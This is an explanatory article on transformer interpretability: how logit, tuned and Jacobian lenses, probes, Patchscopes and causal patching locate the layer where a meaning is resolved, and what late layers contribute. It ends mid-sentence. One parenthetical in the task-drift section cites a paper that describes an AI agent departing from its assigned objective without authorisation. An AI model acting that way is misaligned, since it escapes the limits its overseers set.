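# What the late layers of a language model do after the meaning has been computed

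## What does it mean for a transformer to have resolved a meaning?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through a stack of similar layers, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Given some text, the model assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 has 48. Researchers can inspect the model's internal state after any layer, and they often find the meaning of a phrase, or the answer to a question, well before the last one. They disagree about what the remaining layers contribute. Those layers may add little, do a different job, or even spoil a correct result, and they may also do work that the usual methods of inspection miss. To decide between these possibilities, we need to define what it means for a model to have resolved a meaning at a given layer, and that depends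 on how the architecture carries information from layer to layer.

### From text to prediction

A competent model continues the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City". The meaning to resolve is that of "The Statue of Liberty", which refers to one particular monument, and the answer to produce is the city. The answer can change while the meaning of the name stays fixed. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) lists almost the same prompt among its factual-recall examples, with "stands in" instead of "is located in", and gives "New York Harbor" as the target answer.

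The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on that model's internals. If each word here is one token, the prompt has seven tokens and the answer three. The model produces the answer one token at a time, so at the end of the prompt it only has to predict "New". It then appends "New" to the text and runs again to get "York".

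A lookup table, the embedding, converts each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. From there on every position in the text has one running vector of that size, the residual stream. Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step, and both add their output to the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set this out in equations that come to the following, where h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, a(l) the output of attention and m(l) the output of the feed-forward step:

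a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = FeedForward(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the position's vector. A mask blocks later positions, so the vector at "Statue" cannot contain information from "Liberty". The feed-forward step works on each position separately. Some models, including GPT-J, give both steps the same input, but still add both outputs to the vector.

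*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised this picture of a shared stream that layers read from and write to. Much of the research on late layers (roughly the second half of the stack) relies on it. The final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all the updates, so a researcher can isolate a layer's contribution by subtracting h(l) from h(l+1), or delete that contribution and run the rest of the model without it. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Since every layer writes to the same vector, researchers can try to translate that vector into words at any depth, as *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) does with the model's own embedding matrix.

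The normalisation, Norm, rescales the stream to a standard size before each step uses it, so the stream's direction matters more than its length. An update of a given size changes that direction less when the stream is longer. For example, an update of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of length 2 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of length 20 by only about 3. The stream grows with depth, which may help explain why late changes tend to be small.

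After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights of all these components to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, at every position of every training text. Meaning is not part of this objective. In the sentence "The Statue of Liberty is located in New York City", the more probability the model gives to "is" after "Liberty", and to "New" after "in", the smaller its penalty at those positions.

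### Two positions with different jobs

Discussions of where a model "understands" something often run these two positions together.

The vector at "Liberty" starts out as the embedding of that one word, which on its own suggests freedom more than a statue. Attention brings in "Statue of", and over the following layers the vector comes to represent the monument. But after the last layer, the unembedding converts this same vector into a prediction of the next token, which might be "is", "was" or a comma. *interpreting GPT* describes this as a deadline, because the more layers the vector spends looking like the current token, the fewer remain to turn it into the next one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which draws its examples from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also describes a vector that holds little more than the identity of the current token at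 the first layer and is ready for the unembedding at the last.

The word "in" has hardly any meaning to resolve. It is the last position, the only one with access to the whole prompt, and its scores determine the next token, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The vector here has to become the answer, so it needs information from other positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this transfer in GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 factual prompts for each model. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen words, over a window of neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject's own words lowered it by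 up to 60 per cent, and this happened later, in the middle-to-upper layers. In the example, the request for a location ("is located") reaches the last position first, and the place arrives later, from the tokens of "Statue of Liberty".

By then the vector at "Liberty" should encode many facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues took the 50 top-scoring vocabulary items at the subject's last token and counted how many came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top-scoring items at layer 40 of GPT-2's 48 layers still included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". So in that model, the need to predict the next token by the final layer does not remove the subject's meaning early.

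The vector at "Liberty" holds such facts, even though the model only predicts "is" there, because later predictions also shape what the model learns to compute at that position. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal into three parts. The first comes from the prediction at the position itself. The second, pre-caching, comes from predictions at later positions that read this one through attention, so an error at "in" changes what the model learns to compute at "Liberty". The third, circuit sharing, arises because every position uses the same weights, so a feature that improves predictions at one position tends to appear at others.

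It is less clear how much of this is preparation for later tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compare such preparation, called pre-caching, with a simpler "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, in which the features most useful now are also the ones most useful later. They trained models "myopically", blocking the training signal from later predictions to earlier positions. On an artificial task that rewards advance computation, these models did much worse. In one setting, the loss was 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 0.0030 with ordinary training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. On natural language, myopic training made small models such as GPT-2 only slightly worse, which favours breadcrumbs, but the gap widened with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is plausible for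 the monument, since knowing that the phrase names a landmark also helps to predict "is" or "stands".

Other positions can read the vector at "Liberty" only through attention in higher layers, and only the unembedding reads what the last layer writes there. The last layer's update at "Liberty" therefore cannot help to produce "New York City". The update from the layer below can help through one attention step, and updates from lower layers have more steps available. Keeping information about the monument at "Liberty" thus becomes less useful in higher layers, while the top layer's output must still predict "is". In this sense, the architecture builds in a shift from representing the monument to predicting the next word. It does not determine at which layer the shift happens, or whether the information about the monument must be lost. A vector of 1,600 numbers can hold both that information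 and the prediction, and the model can predict "is" as long as the unembedding gives it a high score.

An older experiment suggests that the training objective drives the change. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on different tasks and estimated how much information each layer's vectors held about the input token and the token to predict. In the next-token model, information about the input fell with depth while information about the output rose. In a masked model, which has to restore the token at its own position, information about the token's identity fell and then rose again in the top two layers. The models were small, and the experiment measured the identity of frequent tokens, which is much cruder than the meaning of a phrase.

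### Three senses of "resolved"

In the weakest sense, a meaning is resolved at a layer when it is *readable*, which means that an outside decoder, such as a lens or a probe, can recover it from that layer's vector alone. Whether a meaning counts as readable therefore depends on the decoder. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compared two lenses on the same vectors from a pair of 32-billion-parameter models. A lens with a trained correction for each layer ranked the model's eventual output token first in about 20 per cent of cases from layer 1 onwards. The plain logit lens, which applies the unembedding without any correction, almost never did so before the final phase. A trained decoder can also make a meaning look resolved when it isn't, because the decoder may learn to do part of the task itself. This is a known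 weakness of probes, and Wu and colleagues took care to rule it out.

In a stricter sense, a meaning is resolved when it is *usable*, so that the model's later computation can draw on it. Only an intervention, such as patching, can establish this, by changing the vector and observing the output. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single feed-forward neurons that respond steadily to one named entity at the last token of its name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 per cent of 200 well-known entities. When they reversed the sign of the Barack Obama neuron and tripled its strength, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing neurons this way caused a selective loss of recall for 131 of the 200 entities.

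They also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the vector of an average entity, and switched on the missing entity's neuron. For questions the model could answer with the name present, the correct first token was then among its top five predictions in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent when they switched on another entity's neuron. This is good evidence that the meaning is usable early, but only for popular entities in one model. The causal effects were weaker in the six other models, and the researchers tuned the injection strength for each entity, which inflates the 63.3 per cent figure.

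These neurons give access to who or what the phrase refers to, but that leaves open where the facts about it come from. Geva and colleagues attribute them mainly to the early feed-forward steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) finds that the earliest attention steps contribute more in Qwen-based models. A model may therefore have identified the monument several layers before the vector at "Liberty" contains its location, New York, so we have to specify whether we mean identity or location when we say when the model resolved the phrase.

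In the third sense, a meaning is resolved when it is *stable*, so that the result, once present, survives to the output. Intermediate guesses do change. In one example from *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 is partway through a sentence about a "model with 175". Its middle layers favour "million", but its final layers settle on a comma. The text continued with "billion". Stability matters at "in", because a model that ranks "New" first at layer 30 and something else at the end has given a wrong answer. It hardly matters at "Liberty", because once the last position has collected the information about the city, later layers can overwrite the representation of the monument without changing the answer.

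### Redundancy, task drift and refinement

Suppose a measurement detects the meaning at a middle layer. The layers above it have three common descriptions, which are easy to confuse because all three are consistent with small updates in those layers.

A layer is *redundant* for a given outcome if removing it barely changes that outcome. The outcome has to be named because the same layer can be redundant for one and necessary for another. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten arithmetic word problems. When they skipped a layer from the second half only at earlier tokens, the computation at later tokens barely changed, except for a few layers at the very top. But the second-half layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the token the model was currently predicting.

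*Task drift* is the change from representing the resolved meaning to representing something else, usually the next token. (*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses the term for something different, an AI agent's unauthorised departure from its assigned objective.) If task drift occurs at "Liberty", a decoder for the monument should get worse from layer to layer while a decoder for "is" gets better. The monument decoder's decline is weak evidence on its own, because the model may have moved the information to directions that the decoder does not cover. The evidence is stronger if a new decoder trained at each layer also fails, and if swapping in another monument's vector no longer changes anything that depends on which monument it is.

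*Refinement* consists of small changes that improve an existing prediction without computing a new intermediate result. The leading candidates are already in place when the layer begins, and the layer adjusts their probabilities, for example by slightly raising the probability of "New" relative to "Manhattan". Removing the layer should make the prediction somewhat worse, whereas removing a layer that is redundant for that prediction should not. Later layers should also compute much the same updates without it. If they don't, they depend on something the layer supplied, so its role was not just refinement.

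A single update can be redundant, drift and refinement at once, depending on what it is measured against. Suppose a late layer at "Liberty" raises the probability of "is" from 60 to 70 per cent and degrades the remaining information about the monument, after attention at "in" has already copied what the answer requires. The update is redundant for the answer "New York City", drift for the representation of the monument, and refinement for the prediction of the next word. At the last position, "in", everything a layer writes can still affect the answer. If "New" was already a leading candidate there and a late layer only strengthens it, the layer is refining the prediction. If "New" was nowhere near the top until the layer's attention step fetched it from "Liberty", the layer has done part of the recall itself, however early a decoder could identify the monument at "Liberty".

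## How can one find the layer at which a meaning is resolved?

Researchers can decode a residual vector with a lens, a probe or a second prompt, or they can change the vector and see how the output changes. On the same model, one method may place a result near the first layers while another places it near the last. A claim like "the model has the answer by layer 20" therefore means little unless we know which method produced it and how that method tends to fail.

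### The logit lens

The logit lens, which *interpreting GPT* introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. With h for the residual vector at some layer and U for the unembedding, the formula is

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) · U

The logit lens takes the vector h at a given layer and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It needs no training. The model's final vector equals h plus the updates from all the remaining layers, so applying the lens to h amounts to setting those updates to zero. Researchers usually take the token that the model ranks first in its final output and trace that token's rank through the layers.

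The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could rotate its vector at every layer and still perform the same computation as GPT-2, and the lens would then return nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

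The lens does much worse on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average output. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. By the same measure, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

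They trace the problem to two causes. First, the updates that the lens sets to zero are not zero on average, so the formula leaves out a constant that the model may rely on. Second, features change direction from layer to layer, which they call representational drift, and the unembedding fits only the last layer's directions.

The lens therefore tends to detect a result later than the model computes it. In one example from *interpreting GPT*, the text mentions what people mean when they say "plasma" and then repeats the words "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the lens ranks it highly only in the very last layers. However, the vector at the first mention of the word preserves "plasma" very well. The word was already represented at that earlier position, and the lens shows only when it reaches the last position in a form that the unembedding can read.

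### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues kept the unembedding but added a correction for each layer, with a matrix A and a constant vector b:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)

In the tuned lens, a constant stands in for the missing average update, and a matrix compensates for drift. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output, and leaves the model unchanged. The tuned lens has the same kinds of input and output as the logit lens, but it predicted the next token much better in all the model families tested. For the 1,600-dimensional vectors of the largest GPT-2, each matrix has 2.56 million trainable entries, which is enough to learn a good deal about language.

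For the comparison mentioned earlier, Lombardo and colleagues trained lenses of this kind on 226 million tokens. In the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, the trained lens predicted the model's eventual token, out of about 100,000, in about 20 per cent of cases from layer 1. (Elsewhere the paper gives 28 to 33 per cent for layer 1 and does not explain the difference.) The logit lens predicted it in about 1 per cent of cases in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3 to 10 per cent in the middle layers, and 30 to 50 per cent only in the last fifth.

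They conclude that information about the next token is present from the earliest layers, in a form that the unembedding cannot read. But this lens, like any trained decoder, may have supplied part of the prediction itself. It is trained to make the best guess its formula allows from the vector, whether or not the model has computed that guess. At layer 1, the vector at "in" contains little beyond the word itself. From millions of examples, the lens can learn that the model often predicts "the" after "in". A and b then supply the step from "in" to "the". Testing the lens on new text does not reveal this, because "the" often follows "in" there too.

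Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to predict the model's own output instead of the true next token, so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model had learned. This is sensible, but a lens at layer 1 can still learn an association that the model itself only computes at layer 20.

There is some evidence that this happens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with 33 per cent of the model's final predictions. Almost 80 per cent of these early predictions of frequent tokens had changed by the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was practically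 the identity in the first third of the layers. In those layers, all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every input.

Lombardo and colleagues report that their lens matches the model's choice 20 per cent of the time. A lens that always returned "the" would match it far less often, because "the" makes up only 4 to 5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia. The output of their lens must therefore depend on the input, though the current word alone might be enough to produce that rate.

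Gupta and colleagues argue that the early guesses come from the model rather than the lens. They retrained a lens with "the" contributing 1,000 times less to the training loss, and "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. This is good evidence that the guesses are not an artefact of frequent words dominating the training loss. It does not settle whether the step from the current word to its likely successor happens in the model or in the lens.

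The same bias can hide intermediate results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers one question by first identifying Mars, but the tuned lens returned "red" from 38 per cent of depth onwards. The Jacobian lens, described below, returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The workspace paper suggests that the tuned lens detects early that the answer will be a colour and returns the most likely colour. If so, the early readout should be wrong when the answer is an unusual colour, which a researcher could test.

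### Trained probes

Lenses can only return vocabulary items. A probe can look for any property for which a researcher has labels, such as whether a phrase names a building. The simplest kind is a linear classifier:

P(class) = softmax(W · h + b)

The researcher collects vectors from one layer, labels them, trains the probe's parameters W and b, and tests the probe on new examples. Repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. The resolution layer is the one where accuracy passes a chosen threshold.

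The labels come from outside the model, so a probe can do even more of the task itself than a tuned lens can. If an early vector at "Liberty" contains "Statue" and "Liberty" as two separate words, a probe for cities can learn to add up the evidence from both and return New York, even though the model has not yet combined them. Training the same probe on the word embeddings alone gives a baseline, and only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the model has resolved the meaning by that layer. Testing the probe on names absent from its training data also helps.

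Probes can also miss information that is there. They need enough examples of every class, and a researcher has to choose the classes in advance.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, avoid training by using a language model as the decoder. They take the vector h from position i and layer l of one prompt, and insert it into a run on a different prompt:

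h*(i*, l*) ← f(h(i, l))

A researcher chooses the target prompt, the position i* and layer l* at which to insert the vector, the model that runs the target prompt, and a map f, which can leave the vector unchanged. The output is the text the model then generates. The target prompt for decoding names listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with the placeholder "x", where the vector was replaced.

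When Vicuna 13B processed "Diana, Princess of Wales", vectors from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom, and those from layers 4 and 5 produced descriptions of a royal title. The vector from layer 6 produced text naming Diana herself, so layer 6 is the resolution layer by this measure.

The vector need not contain everything in the description. The description from layer 6 also gave the years 1961–1997, but the model runs its remaining layers after the insertion, and these may have added the dates. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information. With the new prompt, however, those layers cannot take anything more from the original text.

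They also compared this method with logistic-regression probes on twelve kinds of fact in GPT-J. When the fact was a company's chief executive, the Patchscope was right in 47.8 per cent of cases and the probe in 5.0 per cent. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, so low probe accuracy is poor evidence that the facts were absent. The scoring also favoured the Patchscope, which was counted as correct if inserting the vector at any layer led to the right answer within 20 tokens, whereas the probe had a single guess.

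The most serious difficulty in studying late layers is interpreting odd text. Suppose a vector from a late layer at "Liberty" makes the model describe something unrelated. The vector may no longer represent the monument, or the model may be unable to use this kind of vector in the target prompt. If the vector goes in at the same late layer it came from, as in the experiment on names, few layers remain to process it, and the words generated afterwards can still attend to what the lower layers computed for the placeholder "x". In that experiment, the descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the placeholder caused the decline. If the vector goes in at an early layer instead, it is processed by weights trained on early vectors, which represent things differently.

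Two controls would distinguish lost meaning from failed decoding. The first tests the insertion point by taking an early vector that normally gives a good description and inserting it at the late layer. If this also produces odd text, the insertion point is the problem. The second tests the format. The researcher trains a linear map from late vectors to early ones on one set of names, applies it to late vectors from other names, and inserts the results at an early layer. If the model then produces correct descriptions, the late vectors still held the meaning, because the map is unlikely to supply descriptions of names it was not trained on. If it does not, and a new probe trained on the late layer also fails, the meaning has probably gone or taken a form that no linear method can recover.

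The comparison with probes suggests that some failures are decoding failures. Every layer was tested as the insertion point, and the cases where the Patchscope did worse than the probe were almost all in later layers. A probe learns each layer's format separately, so if it still finds the fact in a layer, the fact has not disappeared.

### The Jacobian lens

The workspace paper (2026) replaces the tuned lens's trained matrix with one that it calculates from the model. The Jacobian ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t) is a matrix that describes how a small change to the vector at position t would change the final vector at position t′. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts:

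J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(Norm(J · h) · U)

The lens outputs a ranked list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. J is not trained to match the model's output, so no training objective rewards the lens for anticipating that output.

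The paper compares the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept, like Mars above, that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, and the tuned lens did worst. For predicting the model's next token, however, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. The Jacobian lens is therefore good for finding a meaning but poor for finding the layer at which the final token takes the lead.

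The lens only has directions for single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. A missing word is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. When a passage called for a past-tense continuation, "past" never appeared in the readout, although the model's predictions fit the tense.

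In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be too crude an approximation across so many layers. The researchers partly checked this with an experiment that used no lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, varied the proportions, and measured where each layer's vector lay on the line between the vectors for the two unmixed countries. In the early layers, its position followed the proportions. From about 38 per cent of depth, the vector lay close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold proportion. The readouts become intelligible at about the same depth, so something in the model does change there. But unmixed country names began to appear in the readout earlier, so 38 per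 cent is not the depth at which ordinary names are resolved.

### Causal patching

Later layers may be unable to use information that a probe can read, because they respond only to certain directions in the residual stream, while the probe can use any direction that improves its predictions. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance.

The workspace paper gives an idea of how large the gap can be between what a probe can identify and what affects the model's output. The researchers split vectors representing particular concepts into a part built from 16 Jacobian-lens directions, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped in part of a different item's vector. When they swapped in the lens part, the new item reached the top five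 outputs in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped in the remainder, rescaled to the same size, it did so in 5 per cent. A probe could probably identify the concept from the remainder, even though the remainder had almost no influence on what the model named.

Causal patching tests for use directly. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, A and B, and copies a vector from one run into the other:

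h_B(i, l) ← h_A(i, l)

A researcher can run the model on two prompts, "The Statue of Liberty is located in" (run A) and "The Eiffel Tower is located in" (run B). At one layer, the researcher replaces the vector at "Tower" in run B with the vector at "Liberty" from run A, lets the rest of run B continue as usual, and measures how its output changes. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "New" (the start of "New York"), the vector at that layer already held the information that later layers use to find the city.

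If the answer stays "Paris", what this means depends on the layer. At an early layer, the vector may not yet represent the monument. At a late layer, it may represent the monument, but the last position has already received "Paris" from "Tower". At the last position, by contrast, copying the vector after the final layer always transfers A's prediction, because nothing else determines the output there, so only the earliest layer at which the answer changes is informative.

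Gupta and colleagues used patching to check a tuned lens. They took vectors at the answer position from a sentiment task, where the valid answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted them into multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when the vectors came from early layers, but with a sentiment when they came from later ones. They had predicted that this change would occur at the first layer where the lens's top-ranked tokens were all valid options. The prediction was good for Pythia-6.9B, GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, but patching showed that it was too late for Llama3-8B, where near misses such as "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top-ranked tokens.

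### From ranks to a number of redundant layers

Even with a reliable lens, the researcher has to decide which point on the curve counts as the resolution layer. In an imaginary eight-layer model that finally predicts "New" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in", a lens might rank "New" at 900, 40, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1 after successive layers.

| Definition of the resolution layer | Layer | Later layers, "redundant" by this count |
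|---|---|---|
| "New" first enters the top three | 3 | five (4 to 8) |
| "New" first reaches rank 1 | 4 | four (5 to 8) |
| "New" reaches rank 1 and stays there (saturation) | 6 | two (7 and 8) |

The model could have stopped as early as the layer where the final token first reaches rank 1 and still given the same token. Counting from there gives four redundant layers, but two of them change the ranking. Layer 5 moves "New" down to second place and layer 6 returns it to first, so a model that stopped after layer 5 would have given the wrong token. The saturation count excludes both layers. By either measure, a researcher can identify the layer only in hindsight, because nothing at layer 4 shows that the top-ranked token will also be the final one.

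Gupta and colleagues mainly report the first arrival, which they treat as the minimum computation a token needs, and they found a similar overall pattern with the last arrival. The first arrival can make common words look easier to predict than they are. Early tuned-lens readouts consist mostly of such words, so a token like "the" will often reach rank 1 by coincidence, lose it, and regain it later when further computation supports the prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average, and content words closer to layer 20. Some of that gap may come from coincidental early matches.

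A token's rank also doesn't show its probability. "New" might have a probability of 30 per cent after layer 6 and 90 per cent after layer 8. Layers 7 and 8 would be redundant for choosing the top token, but not for setting its probability, which matters when a program samples from the output instead of taking the top token. The ranks depend on the lens too. With the logit lens, "New" might stay outside the top hundred until layer 7 and reach first place only at layer 8, in which case none of the eight layers would count as redundant.

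## Do the later layers repeat what is already computed?

Many late layers do little to change the model's top-ranked token. A lens often shows that token in first place several layers before the end, and it stays there through the remaining layers. But these layers keep changing the scores of the other candidates, and skipping them one at a time changes the current prediction.

### The top token often settles early

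Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, called this early settling a saturation event. They applied the unembedding to the intermediate vectors of two small models, GPT-2 (the 24-layer version) and WikiLM (16 layers, trained on Wikipedia), and looked for the update that moved the token the model finally predicted into first place, where it stayed. Across 2,000 examples, feed-forward updates before the last layer produced 1,579 such events in GPT-2 and 1,184 in WikiLM. Each example has at most one such event, so in both models more than half of the predictions had settled before the last layer.

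Geva and colleagues also used saturation to save computation. The output of a feed-forward step is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and only the weights depend on the input. At each layer, they compared the ten vectors that contributed most with the vectors that were active during saturation in 10,000 other examples. When the match was close enough, they stopped the model and read off its top token. In WikiLM, this token matched the full model's in 94.1 per cent of cases, and in those cases stopping early saved an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers.

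About a fifth of WikiLM's computation was therefore redundant for choosing the top token. Those layers still wrote to the stream, though. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, some of the strongest contributions lowered the score of the leading token. Some of these contributions came from vectors that promote rare words. These vectors were active mostly when the prediction was easy, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that they carry the prediction through to the output without changing its top tokens.

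### The lower ranks keep moving

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked what the model computes after its top token has settled. They extended the definition of saturation to every rank, so the k-th saturation layer is the one after which the token in k-th place no longer changes. In one of their examples from the 48-layer GPT-2, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46.

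The main test used 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles. It included only tokens whose top-ranked prediction had settled within the first 85 per cent of the layers, so that enough layers remained to study. On average, the top five predictions settled in order of rank. The same held for an image classifier, and for the top three predictions in a speech-recognition model.

The stream keeps changing direction after its top token has settled, which is evidence against pure repetition. If the layers after saturation only rewrote what the stream already contained, its direction and the order of all the scores would stay the same, and the second and third places would be settled by the time the first was. The continued change in direction can affect the generated text when a program samples from the top few tokens. Lioubashevski and colleagues therefore warn that judging a layer only by the top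 token may make necessary computation look redundant.

The order is only a tendency, however. The appendix to *Looking Beyond The Top-1* gives a stricter version of Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orderings agree:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of ranks that settle in the expected order, and D is the number that settle in the reverse order or at the same layer. The average was 0.187, so about 59 per cent of pairs settled in the expected order. Since ties count against the order, a random arrangement would score below zero, and the result is further above chance than it looks. But an untrained GPT-2 with random weights scored 0.082, or about 54 per cent of pairs.

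Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order comes from the architecture. They propose that the model works through separate tasks, one for each rank, and moves to the next when a rank settles. A simpler explanation also fits the result for random weights. Among 50,000 scores, the highest few tend to lie far apart while lower ones crowd together, so a small change is more likely to swap fourth and fifth place than first and second. If the updates turn the stream less and less with depth, first place will tend to settle before second, and second before third, even in a network that computes nothing useful.

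They offer two further pieces of evidence for separate tasks. A linear classifier predicted from a single vector which rank would settle next, with 91.4 per cent accuracy where chance was 20 per cent. In the untrained model, accuracy was 86.1 per cent where chance was 33.3 per cent, so most of this information doesn't depend on training either.

The other evidence comes from an intervention by Lioubashevski and colleagues. They took pairs of positions in the same text with the same final top token, where the token settled at least ten layers earlier at one position than at the other. When they copied the vector from the position where it settled earlier into the other position, the top token often settled at once, provided the vector came from the saturation layer or later. They interpret this as flipping a switch that makes the model move on. But a vector that already ranks the token first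 by a safe margin could have the same effect without a switch.

Their last experiment bears more directly on whether the changes in the lower ranks are useful. They took cases where GPT-2's top token was wrong and checked whether its second choice was right. It was right 32 per cent of the time when it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17 per cent when it settled only in the last layer. This suggests that an early second choice is more than noise. Some of the difference may come from the texts, because when a context has only two plausible continuations, the second choice is easier both to settle early and to get right.

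### How far each late layer turns the stream

The rankings show that the late layers change something, but not how much. Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the changes directly in 2025, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Their main figures come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. They chose math because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to disturbed layers.

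For each layer, Csordás and colleagues divided the length of the update by the length of the stream that it was added to:

relative size = |a(l) + m(l)| / |h(l)|

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for the attention steps. It stayed low until it rose again in the last few layers.

Suppose a layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 100. (These are illustrative numbers, not measurements from Llama.) The update's relative size is 0.05, and it turns the stream by arctan(5/100), or about 2.9 degrees. The choice between two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores, so even a turn this small can reverse the choice when the scores are close.

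Take "New" and "Manhattan" as candidates after "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and write u for a token's column in the unembedding:

score(New) − score(Manhattan) = Norm(h) · (u_New − u_Manhattan)

For simplicity, suppose the difference between the two columns is a vector of length 1 and the normalisation leaves the stream's length at 100. If "Manhattan" leads by 2, the stream is at about 91 degrees to the difference vector, so an update at right angles to the stream can point almost exactly along that vector. An update of length 5 in this direction adds 5 to the score difference, which puts "New" ahead by 3. The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so "Manhattan" goes from being e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "New" to being e³, or about 20, times less likely. If "Manhattan" had led by 20, it would still be ahead after the same update.

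Small turns can also add up over the 40 layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Forty updates of length 5, each at right angles to an original stream of length 100, would turn it by about 63 degrees if they all pointed the same way, and by about 18 degrees if they were also at right angles to one another.

So the size of an update says little about its effect unless we also know its direction. Csordás and colleagues measured one aspect of direction, the cosine of the angle between the update and the stream:

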